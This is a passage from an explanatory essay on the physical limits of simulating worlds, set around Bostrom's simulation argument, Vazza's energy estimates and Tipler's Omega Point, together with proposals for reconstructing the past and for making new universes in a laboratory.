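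At the speed Frontier-E sustained, about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the calculation would take between a billion and a trillion years. Another thirty to forty doublings in speed, or 60 to 80 years at two years each, would reduce it to one year. That is far less than the five centuries or so of growth needed to match the universe, but the estimate covers only the hardware. Nobody yet knows how to write the software, and Bostrom assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious.

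Bostrom argues more broadly that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become able to run such simulations, almost none that become able choose to run many, or we are almost certainly living in one.

### Filling in detail where someone looks

Bostrom's estimate leaves out nearly all of the physical world. He suggests that the program could omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. It could generate microscopic detail only when somebody looked through a microscope. Because the program would also simulate people's brains, it could detect that someone was about to look and have the detail ready in time. If it made a mistake, its operators could edit the person's memory or rerun the simulation from a few seconds earlier.

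Video games already draw only what the player can see, and some create new landscape as the player explores. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, adds that dreams usually convince the dreamer, even though a human brain alone produces them.

The invented details would have to agree with one another. If two laboratories examine the same rock ten years apart, their results must match. A game can handle this by generating the rock from a short stored code that always gives the same output. This works for things that stay the same, but rivers erode their banks and metal rusts even when nobody is watching. The program would need to estimate these changes, and the more carefully people measured, the more accurate its estimates would have to be.

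Computers are a harder case because people build them so that unseen microscopic events produce results that anyone can check. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that the simulation may therefore have to follow computers down to their individual logic elements, which could eventually take more computation than simulating the brains. A chip with a billion gates, all switching a billion times a second, performs 10¹⁸ gate operations per second, ten times his highest figure for a brain. If the world's computers now perform 6 × 10²⁶ operations per second, as Lloyd's deliberately high starting figure implies, their total is already close to the 8 × 10²⁶ for eight billion brains at 10¹⁷ each.

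The operators could avoid most of the computation needed to simulate a computer by running its programs directly on their own hardware, without imitating each logic gate. But the computation required would still rise as the simulated people built more computers, especially if they ran simulations of their own. Bostrom answers that the operators could end the simulation or prevent the simulated people from using too much computing power.

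Some quantum systems also seem to be very hard for classical computers to simulate. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that such systems could be evidence against a simulation on a classical computer, and that their absence from nature could be a sign of a simulation. Bostrom replies that the simulation's operators could use a quantum computer or fake the measurements. Faking works only when people can't check the answer. If a simulated quantum computer factors a huge number, for example, anyone can multiply the factors to check them, so the operators would need the real ones.

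Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2014), in *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation*, looked for traces that a simulation on a grid might leave. A cubic grid has preferred directions, which could affect where the most energetic cosmic rays appear to come from. The energies of observed cosmic rays imply that any such grid has a spacing below about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Bostrom objects that physicists already know how to remove most such effects from their own simulations, and that a uniform grid across the universe would waste an extraordinary amount of computing power.

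Operators who can edit memories can hide any error, so no experiment by the people inside could rule out that they live in a partial simulation. This makes partial simulation a poor scientific hypothesis about our own world. The inability to test it from inside is less of a problem for someone who wants to build such a simulation, since the builder can watch from outside and see whether it works.

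### Vazza's energy estimates

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculates what it would take to simulate the observable universe, the Earth, and the Earth at lower resolution without these shortcuts. He uses the Bekenstein bound to find the most information each could hold, then calculates the energy required by applying the Landauer limit to every bit at 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of space.

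| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to write every bit once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ J |
| Earth | Planck length | 10⁷⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁵² J |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ J |

Vazza calculates that the observable universe contains only 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules, so he concludes that simulating it in full is impossible. By his figures, simulating the Earth would take roughly the energy in the mass of 140,000 Suns to start, and about as much again for each step.

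For the low-resolution Earth, he asks how coarse a simulation could be without contradicting experiments. Neutrinos from distant galaxies pass through the planet, and the most energetic one detected so far had a wavelength of about 10⁻²³ metres. He takes this wavelength as the largest allowed grid spacing. The memory would then need no more energy than the Sun emits in two minutes, but the computer would be too slow. Light crosses that distance in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes more than 10³¹ steps. Even on a black hole, the fastest computer he considers, simulating one second would take roughly 1.3 million to 95 million years (4 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds).

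With time steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, a simulated second would take up to three hours. Vazza thinks supplying the necessary power to a black hole with a radius of about a nanometre would still be impossible. He also tried a million imaginary universes with different physical constants and found that the low-resolution Earth would be feasible in some of them, so his conclusion applies only to computers in a universe like ours.

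The calculations for full resolution are less decisive than they look. The Bekenstein bound is very loose for an object like the Earth. At a hundred bits per atom, a detailed classical description of the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms would take 10⁵² bits, and Vazza's figure is about 10²³ times larger. He accepts that a system may need fewer bits than the maximum, but considers a reduction by several powers of ten implausible. The Landauer limit is also the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, not to store one, so a mostly reversible computer would not have to spend that energy on every bit at every step.

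Vazza's estimate from neutrinos does not describe a working grid, because a grid fine enough to show their wavelength everywhere inside the Earth would have about 6 × 10⁸⁹ cells, far more than the memory he allows could hold. The simulation also does not need a grid. Physicists who simulate neutrino detectors trace each particle's path and use probabilities to decide whether it hits anything. Almost all neutrinos cross the Earth without hitting anything, so the program has nothing to calculate along most of the path.

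Bostrom replies that criticisms like Vazza's "miss the point", because his argument never required a complete physical simulation. Edge and Brown (2026) make the same objection in a published commentary on the paper. Their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* reports that Vazza briefly considers simulating experience alone. He expects the computing power needed to "quickly escalate" once many people share a consistent world and do experiments in it. Edge and Brown answer that this is only an assertion, and that the world needs to be consistent only where someone is checking it.

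They also cite research suggesting that people take in and act on only about ten bits of information per second. This suggests that simulating people's surroundings would take little computation, but it hardly reduces Bostrom's estimate, which already treats the senses as negligible and counts the computation inside the brain. A paper that draws on biology and borrows Vazza's title, *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe*, likewise proposes a simulation that calculates events only when an observer is involved.

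In a social media post responding to the commentary, Vazza (2026) stood by his conclusions and attributed the disagreement to a clash of scholarly cultures. His paper makes a strong case against simulating the Earth in uniform detail, but it doesn't show how quickly the computing power needed for Bostrom's scheme would grow. Nobody has yet worked that out, and it depends on how much the simulated people measure and compute.

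### Prediction, science and experience

For prediction, a partial simulation is useful until its errors grow too large. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e₀ and doubles every T days, it reaches a size e that makes the forecast useless after

T × log₂(e/e₀) days.

The same formula gives the dates for universe-scale computing, but here the logarithm limits how much extra computing power helps. Suppose errors double every two days and the initial errors are proportional to the grid spacing. Halving the spacing would then take sixteen times the computing power and extend the forecast by two days. It would also require better instruments, because a finer grid doesn't help without measurements of the air in each cell. Even very large computers therefore could not forecast the weather on a particular day centuries ahead.

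Science often doesn't need predictions of individual events. Frontier-E contains about 570,000 galaxy clusters, none of which is a copy of a real one. Cosmologists compare the number and arrangement of these clusters with telescope observations, and if the two don't match, something in the theory or the approximations is wrong. They can check whether missing detail affects a result by repeating part of the simulation at higher resolution.

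A simulation can reveal unexpected consequences of the laws its programmers put in, but not laws they left out. This is a particular problem for simulations that generate detail only on demand. If a simulated physicist does an experiment whose result the operators don't know, the program has to calculate the physics properly or make something up. An invented result might satisfy the physicist, but the operators would learn nothing about nature from it.

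Of the uses for a partial simulation, providing experiences tolerates the most approximation. A simulated city needs weather that is plausible for the season, but that weather need not have happened anywhere. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* mentions an objection by Hossenfelder that climate models can't resolve weather below about ten kilometres. This limit matters for reproducing the real climate, but much less for convincing a simulation's inhabitants. For the same reason, a convincing simulation of a medieval city could be wrong about every person who lived there.

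## Recreating the past or making a new universe

To recreate the past rather than just imitate it convincingly, a simulation has to accurately reproduce the people who lived then. Frank Tipler's plan for this is the most ambitious, and it depends on the universe ending in a collapse.

### Tipler's Omega Point

Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, treats a human being as a machine and the soul as a program that runs on the brain. On this view, life can go on forever if computation continues until the end of time, the total amount of computation is infinite, and memory grows without limit. Tipler includes the last condition because a computer with a fixed memory has a finite number of states and would eventually repeat itself.

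A collapsing universe has only a finite time left by the clock, so its inhabitants would have to think faster and faster. Suppose they have a billion thoughts between one second and half a second before the end, another billion in the next quarter of a second, and so on. The number of thoughts then grows without limit, although less than a second passes.

Tipler starts with a closed universe, whose space is finite but has no edge, like a three-dimensional version of the surface of a ball. Its expansion eventually reverses, and life must spread to every part of it in time to control the collapse.

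A universe rarely shrinks at the same rate in every direction, and physicists call the unevenness shear. Radiation becomes hotter along the direction that shrinks faster, and engines can run on the temperature difference. Life would get the most energy if one direction shrank while the other two stayed the same. This kind of collapse is unstable but also chaotic, so small pushes at the right moments have large effects, and Tipler expects life to use them to steer the collapse.

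Steering also has to keep distant regions in contact. In an ordinary collapse, event horizons form and cut regions off from one another, so no mind that spanned several regions could survive. But while the universe shrinks about seventyfold in one direction, light has time to travel all the way round it that way. Life would then steer a similar collapse in each of the other two directions and repeat the cycle infinitely many times. Every place would stay in contact with every other, and all their histories would end at a single point, the Omega Point. The physicist Charles Misner had proposed a similar sequence for the beginning of the universe, but he abandoned it because it was too unlikely to happen by itself.

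The energy for all this comes from gravity. In a closed universe, the negative energy of gravity exactly balances the positive energy of everything else. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the energy available to life rises without limit.

With unlimited memory, life could bring back the dead by simulating every possible person. In *Genesis*, Tipler uses the Bekenstein bound to calculate that anything with the size and mass of a human being holds at most 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits. The number of possible people is therefore finite, and simulating them all would include everyone who has ever lived. Tipler calls a perfect simulation an emulation and argues that an emulation of a person is that person. People also become entangled with one another and with their surroundings, so an exact copy might require simulating every possible visible universe, and he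 puts the number of these at 10^(10¹²³).

Tipler thinks future life would recreate its own past as part of its drive to learn everything about it. The dead would experience no time between death and revival.

### Whether a collapse allows unlimited computation

Lloyd calculated how much computing a collapse allows if radiation fills the universe and it shrinks evenly, like the Big Bang in reverse. Take a region that shrinks along with space, and let t be the time left before the end. The energy in the region grows as t^(−1/2), and the number of operations per second grows with it. From time t₁ to the end, the total is proportional to

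∫₀^t₁ (t₁/t)^(1/2) dt = 2t₁.

This total is finite, and only twice what the region could have done at its starting speed. The total would be infinite only if the energy grew as 1/t or faster.

Lloyd's result does not apply directly to Tipler's collapse, which is uneven. When shear dominates, the volume of a region shrinks in proportion to t, and the energy density associated with the shear rises as 1/t². The energy in the region then grows as 1/t, which just meets Lloyd's condition.

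But at that rate, each halving of the remaining time adds the same number of operations. There are about 144 halvings between the last second and the last Planck time (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), so nearly all of the infinite total would have to come after that. Physicists have no tested theory for such short times. Lloyd thinks quantum gravity sets a maximum density for both energy and bits, which would make an infinite total unlikely.

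Tipler's timetable depends on the last instants of the universe. He calculates that memory grows roughly as 1/t, where t is the time remaining, so there would be room for 10^(10¹²³) bits only about 10^(−10¹²³) seconds before the end.

The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed Tipler's book for *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". His main physical objection, which the philosopher Graham Oppy quotes in *Colonising the Galaxies*, is that the rising temperature would break up molecules, then atoms, then nuclei, and with them any stored information. Tipler's answer in the book is that life would transfer its information to waves that fill all of space before the universe becomes too hot for molecules, using the universe itself as the container. He does not show how anyone could build a working computer out of such waves.

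Ellis and D. H. Coule also argued that the area of a collapsing universe limits its memory, which would therefore shrink to nothing. Tipler replies that this limit would violate the second law of thermodynamics at about 6 × 10¹⁷ kelvin, where known physics should still hold. Later work supports his view that the simple area rule fails in collapsing universes, and in 1999 the physicist Raphael Bousso replaced it with a rule based on light rays. This removes one objection but doesn't show that memory can grow for ever.

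Tipler also made predictions that observers could check, and the table compares five of them with later measurements. Particle masses are in GeV, and one GeV is a little more than the mass of a proton.

| Tipler's prediction (1994) | Later measurements |
|---|---|
| Space is closed | Flat to within about 0.2 percent, so it could still be closed if it is very large |
| Expansion rate of at most 45 km/s per 3.26 million light-years | 67 to 73 |
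| Top quark of 165 to 205 GeV | About 173 GeV |
| Higgs boson of 200 to 240 GeV | 125 GeV |
| Early density variations equally strong at all scales | Slightly stronger at large scales |

Tipler's plan for moving information out of molecules uses the Higgs field to slow the universe's collapse, so he predicted the Higgs boson mass that gave the plan the best chance of working. The true mass doesn't make the plan impossible, but his prediction was wrong, and so was his prediction of the expansion rate.

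### Tipler's answer to accelerating expansion

A universe whose expansion keeps accelerating never collapses. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) accepts that the acceleration is real but argues that our descendants will stop it. He predicts that people will learn to convert all of the mass in matter into energy by reversing the process that created matter in the early universe. Fusing hydrogen into helium converts only 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's mass.

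According to Tipler, the universe's excess of matter over antimatter keeps the Higgs field slightly above its lowest energy, and this extra energy makes the universe's expansion accelerate. As civilisations used up matter, the field would fall to its lowest energy, the acceleration would stop and the universe would collapse. No accepted theory connects dark energy to the amount of matter in this way. By his figures, the energy density of the Higgs field is about 10⁵⁵ times that of dark energy. He assumes, but does not derive, that something else would cancel the Higgs field's energy density exactly.

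Our descendants could reach only about ten billion light-years, and matter beyond that distance would also have to disappear. Tipler concludes that other civilisations must exist, about one in each region of that size, and that they will all do the same. He also proposes a way to test the underlying physics without finding other civilisations. If he is right, the cosmic background radiation should pass through poor conductors more easily than ordinary heat radiation at the same temperature.

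Tipler is confident about this because he thinks the laws of physics require the universe to collapse. In quantum mechanics, the present state of the universe determines its past as well as its future, a property called unitarity. Stephen Hawking had argued that a black hole destroys information when it evaporates completely, which would violate unitarity. In a universe that expanded forever, every black hole would evaporate. Tipler infers that the universe must collapse before that happens, and do so without event horizons.

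The astronomer Martin Rees objected that he and many other physicists did not accept Hawking's proof. Tipler answered that every other solution to the problem needs new laws of physics. Hawking changed his mind in 2004, and calculations since 2019 suggest that information escapes from evaporating black holes without the universe having to collapse.

Tipler, Graber and colleagues show in *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* that the kind of ending Tipler needs is at least mathematically possible. They describe a model in which information eventually gets out of every black hole. But in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, Tipler cites a proof that such endings have measure zero, meaning a closed universe picked at random would have no chance of ending this way. Removing the horizons would also take infinitely many manipulations. Tipler treats this as evidence that life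 must be there to perform them, but it is at least as reasonable to conclude that the universe will not end in an Omega Point.

### Recovering the past from its traces

Hans Moravec's plan for recreating the past needs neither a collapsing universe nor infinite memory. In *Mind Children*, he imagined a simulator made of superdense matter, such as a neutron star, that could follow the whole surface of the Earth atom by atom and run time forwards or backwards. According to Tipler, Moravec expected machines to bring back the dead before they had filled the Milky Way. Both men think a copy of someone's essential personality would be enough, even if it was not exact in every quantum detail. Moravec later reasoned that machines might replay human history many times, in which case we are more likely to be in a replay than in the original.

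Moravec's machines would need traces of the actual past to recover it. If the laws of physics preserve information, every event leaves traces, but they spread out and mix with everything else. Light that left the Earth a thousand years ago is now a thousand light-years away, and no probe can catch up with it.

Some of that light could come back by reflection. In 2008, astronomers studied light that dust clouds had reflected towards the Earth from a supernova first seen in 1572. A person is much fainter, giving off about 10²³ photons of body heat per second. Even with nothing in the way, a one-square-metre mirror 500 light-years away would catch one of them about every 90 million years, and that photon would carry almost no information about what the person was thinking.

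The collapse Tipler describes would solve part of this problem, because all light would eventually converge on the Omega Point. He admits he has ignored that walls and clouds absorb light, and that the remaining light loses the fine detail a reconstruction would need.

Tracing atoms backwards from their present positions fails for a related reason. In air, each collision between molecules magnifies an error in their paths roughly two hundredfold. Even if someone knew every position in the sealed litre of air to within a Planck length and treated the molecules as simple balls, the calculation would go wrong after about eleven collisions, which take less than two billionths of a second. A longer reconstruction would need still more precise measurements.

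Letters, photographs and DNA last longer, but they leave most of a person unknown. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between its nerve cells. If each connection stores just one bit, the brain has 2^(10¹⁴) possible arrangements, a number with about thirty trillion digits. A gigabyte of records about someone could determine at most 8 × 10⁹ of those bits, or one in 12,500. Knowledge of how brains usually develop would rule out many more arrangements, but it would not reveal what happened on a particular forgotten afternoon.

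### Running every possible past

The Bekenstein bound limits the number of possible states of a brain. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and would fit into a sphere with a radius of seven centimetres, so it holds at most 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. The maximum number of states is 2 raised to that power, a number with nearly 10⁴² digits.

No computer in an accelerating universe could run them all, since even 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, each erasing one bit, would exceed Krauss and Starkman's limit. Brute force works only if memory and computation are unlimited, so Tipler's method depends on the Omega Point and Moravec's cannot use brute force.

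Someone with unlimited computing could run every possible past and still not know which one happened. A program that prints every possible page of text will eventually print a grandmother's lost letter, but it will also print every variation on that letter, with nothing to mark the real one. Tipler's computers would likewise run the life someone led along with every life they might have led. He accepts that they would also create people who never lived, but thinks this does no harm because he holds the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible history is real somewhere.

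Brute force avoids the problem that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, which rules out copying a person exactly. A machine can still produce a state that its builder has specified in advance, so Tipler would build one machine for every possible state, and one of them would produce the person's actual state.

The philosopher Antony Flew objected that even a perfect copy is only a replica, and that rewarding or punishing it for what the original did would be unfair. Tipler answers with an example from physics. Mixing a cubic metre each of two different gases at ordinary pressure can do enough work to light a 40-watt bulb for an hour, but mixing two identical gases can do none. This shows that particles in the same state are fully interchangeable, and Tipler thinks the same must be true of people.

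This argument may apply to a second body built atom by atom, but it does not cover a simulated person, because the computer's atoms are in quite different states from those of a human body. Oppy objects that a simulation only represents a person, as a description does. Someone who believes that the right computation is enough to produce a mind will disagree, but Oppy's other objection would still apply. If the computer reached a copy by running through every possibility, the copy would have no causal connection with the dead person it resembles, so nothing would make it a recovery of that person rather than an invention.

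### Making a universe in a laboratory

Making a new universe avoids the problem of lost records, since nothing in it has to match the past. The physicists Edward Farhi and Alan Guth took up the idea in the 1980s. They started from the theory that a false vacuum drove inflation, the early universe's brief burst of expansion. A false vacuum is a state of space with a very high energy density that can fall only slowly, and its gravity pushes outward. Guth writes in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling* that the whole observed universe could have grown from about ten kilograms of false vacuum. As with Tipler's collapse, the negative energy of gravity balances the new positive energy.

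Ten kilograms is a manageable mass, but it would have to be packed to an unmanageable density. *Solitons as Key Parts to Produce a Universe in the Laboratory* gives the same mass for a false vacuum with an energy scale of 10¹⁴ GeV, about ten billion times the energy of the particle collisions at CERN. The density would be about 2 × 10⁷⁶ kilograms per cubic metre, or 10⁵⁹ times that of an atomic nucleus. At that density, ten kilograms would fit inside a sphere about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ metres in radius.

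McCabe explains in *How to create a universe* that a universe made in a laboratory would lie inside the event horizon of a black hole, so no one in the laboratory would see it expand into the room. According to *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025), observers outside see the bubble's wall collapse, while observers inside see an inflating universe. A wormhole briefly connects the new universe to ours, then pinches off and separates them. A black hole of ten kilograms would evaporate in less than a trillionth of a second and release about as much energy as 200 megatons of TNT, which would probably kill the builders.

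In *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987), Farhi and Guth described a more basic problem. A small bubble of false vacuum collapses under the pressure of the normal space around it. A bubble above a critical size can grow for ever, but they proved that any round bubble of this kind must have begun as a singularity, a place where density is infinite and the known laws fail. Nobody could make a singularity in a laboratory. The proof assumes that a light ray never meets negative energy, a condition that a traversable wormhole has to violate.

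Quantum mechanics may offer a way round this. A particle can sometimes tunnel through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, and a small bubble might turn into a large one in the same way. Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven tried to calculate the probability of this in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* (1990). One of their two methods was flawed, and the other produced a geometry that isn't a proper space, so they could only conjecture a value.

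A small bubble also has very little time to tunnel. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* notes that it collapses almost as soon as it forms. The calculations also assume that bubbles are round, but Anthony Aguirre and Matthew Johnson found in *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles* that those that start small enough lose their round shape before they can tunnel.

Physicists have proposed other starting points, such as a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only a north or a south pole. *The universe out of a breathing bubble* (2008) discusses exotic matter that violates the energy condition. Physicists still usually assume tunnelling. *A Multiverse Outside of the Swampland* (2024) treats it as necessary unless the new universe is produced everywhere in the old one at once. Guth thought the known laws probably allow a man-made universe in principle, but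 he considered the question unsettled, and it remains so.

It would be hard to confirm that an attempt to make a new universe had succeeded. *Child Universes in the Laboratory* describes it as an open question whether anyone outside the new universe could detect it. Seeing a black hole appear and evaporate at the predicted time would not be enough, because an ordinary black hole of the same mass would do the same.

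The makers could not visit their universe or send it messages, but they might be able to choose its laws. Linde (1991), in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, suggested that a "physicist hacker" might have made our universe. The journal's referees objected to this as a dirty joke, according to Merali (2017), in *the idea of creating a new universe in the lab*. Kurzweil concedes that no multiverse theory allows any communication beyond passing on laws and constants, which is a severe restriction. The standard theory of particles has about 25 constants, so if the makers set each one to ten digits, they could pass on fewer than a thousand bits, far too little to describe a person.

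### Universes with descendants

If universes can produce others and pass on their constants, something like natural selection might act on them. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed in 1992 that this happens without any makers. He suggested that matter falling into a black hole rebounds and becomes a new universe, whose constants differ slightly from those of its parent. Universes that form more black holes have more descendants, so after many generations most universes should have constants that favor black holes.

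Physicists can check Smolin's idea because it implies that almost any small change to our constants should reduce the number of black holes. He argued that the constants should make neutron stars collapse easily, and at first he expected none to be heavier than about 1.6 Suns. Astronomers have since found several of about two Suns, and he raised the limit to that. A 2022 measurement of one star gave 2.35 Suns, with an uncertainty of 0.17. The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin has argued that stronger dark energy would eventually produce more black holes, through random fluctuations in empty space. If so, our constants are not the best ones for making black holes.

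The rebound is also speculative. *Creating a world in the laboratory* (1991) examined whether a collapsing universe or black hole could switch to inflation, and found that the phase required for the switch is extremely unstable. When Hawking changed his mind about black holes, he also gave up his belief that new universes branch off inside them.

In 1995, the cosmologist Edward Harrison proposed a version in which advanced beings create universes, in the way that Farhi and Guth had discussed, and choose constants that suit life like their own. Universes that produce intelligence therefore have the most descendants. He thought this could explain why people can understand the universe, since minds somewhat like ours would have designed it. The theory still needs a first universe that produced life without help. A workable method of making universes with chosen constants would be good evidence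 that such a process is possible, but would not show that anyone had used it to make ours.

James Gardner also proposes that intelligent life produces new universes. He compares our universe to John von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine, which needs a blueprint and something to read and duplicate it. In his comparison, the physical constants are the blueprint, and highly advanced life does the copying. Gardner would count the discovery of other intelligent life, or machines that surpass human intelligence, as support for his idea. Neither would be strong evidence, since both could happen in a universe that nobody made.

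John Smart, who studies long-term technological change, expects civilisations to leave the visible universe instead of filling it. According to his 2012 transcension hypothesis, they keep making their computers smaller, denser and more efficient until they live in something like a black hole, where they may meet other civilisations or help to produce new universes. In Kurzweil's terms, their growth would be entirely inward, so there would be no saturation. If Smart is right, astronomers will find signs of young civilisations that suddenly go quiet, but never a galaxy that a civilisation has rebuilt. Finding even one such galaxy would refute the hypothesis. Finding no signs of civilisations would be consistent with it, but also with intelligent life being rare.

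In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Clément Vidal, a philosopher in Brussels, proposes simulating universes as a possible step towards making one. He calls this artificial cosmogenesis, by analogy with artificial life, in which researchers build simple organisms in software to learn what life could be like. Scientists would simulate many universes with different laws and constants to see which produced stars, chemistry and life. In the very distant future, their descendants might use the results to make a real universe, so that life could outlast this one.

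The scientific part of Vidal's programme has begun on a small scale. In 2018, Luke Barnes and colleagues simulated how galaxies would form in universes with more dark energy than ours, and found that a few hundred times as much would have little effect on the formation of stars. Results like this make the amount in our universe look less special and weaken the case for a designer who chose it. If other simulations showed that very few combinations of constants allow life, there would be reason to look for an explanation, but it could still be Smolin's black holes, Harrison's makers or chance among a vast number of universes.
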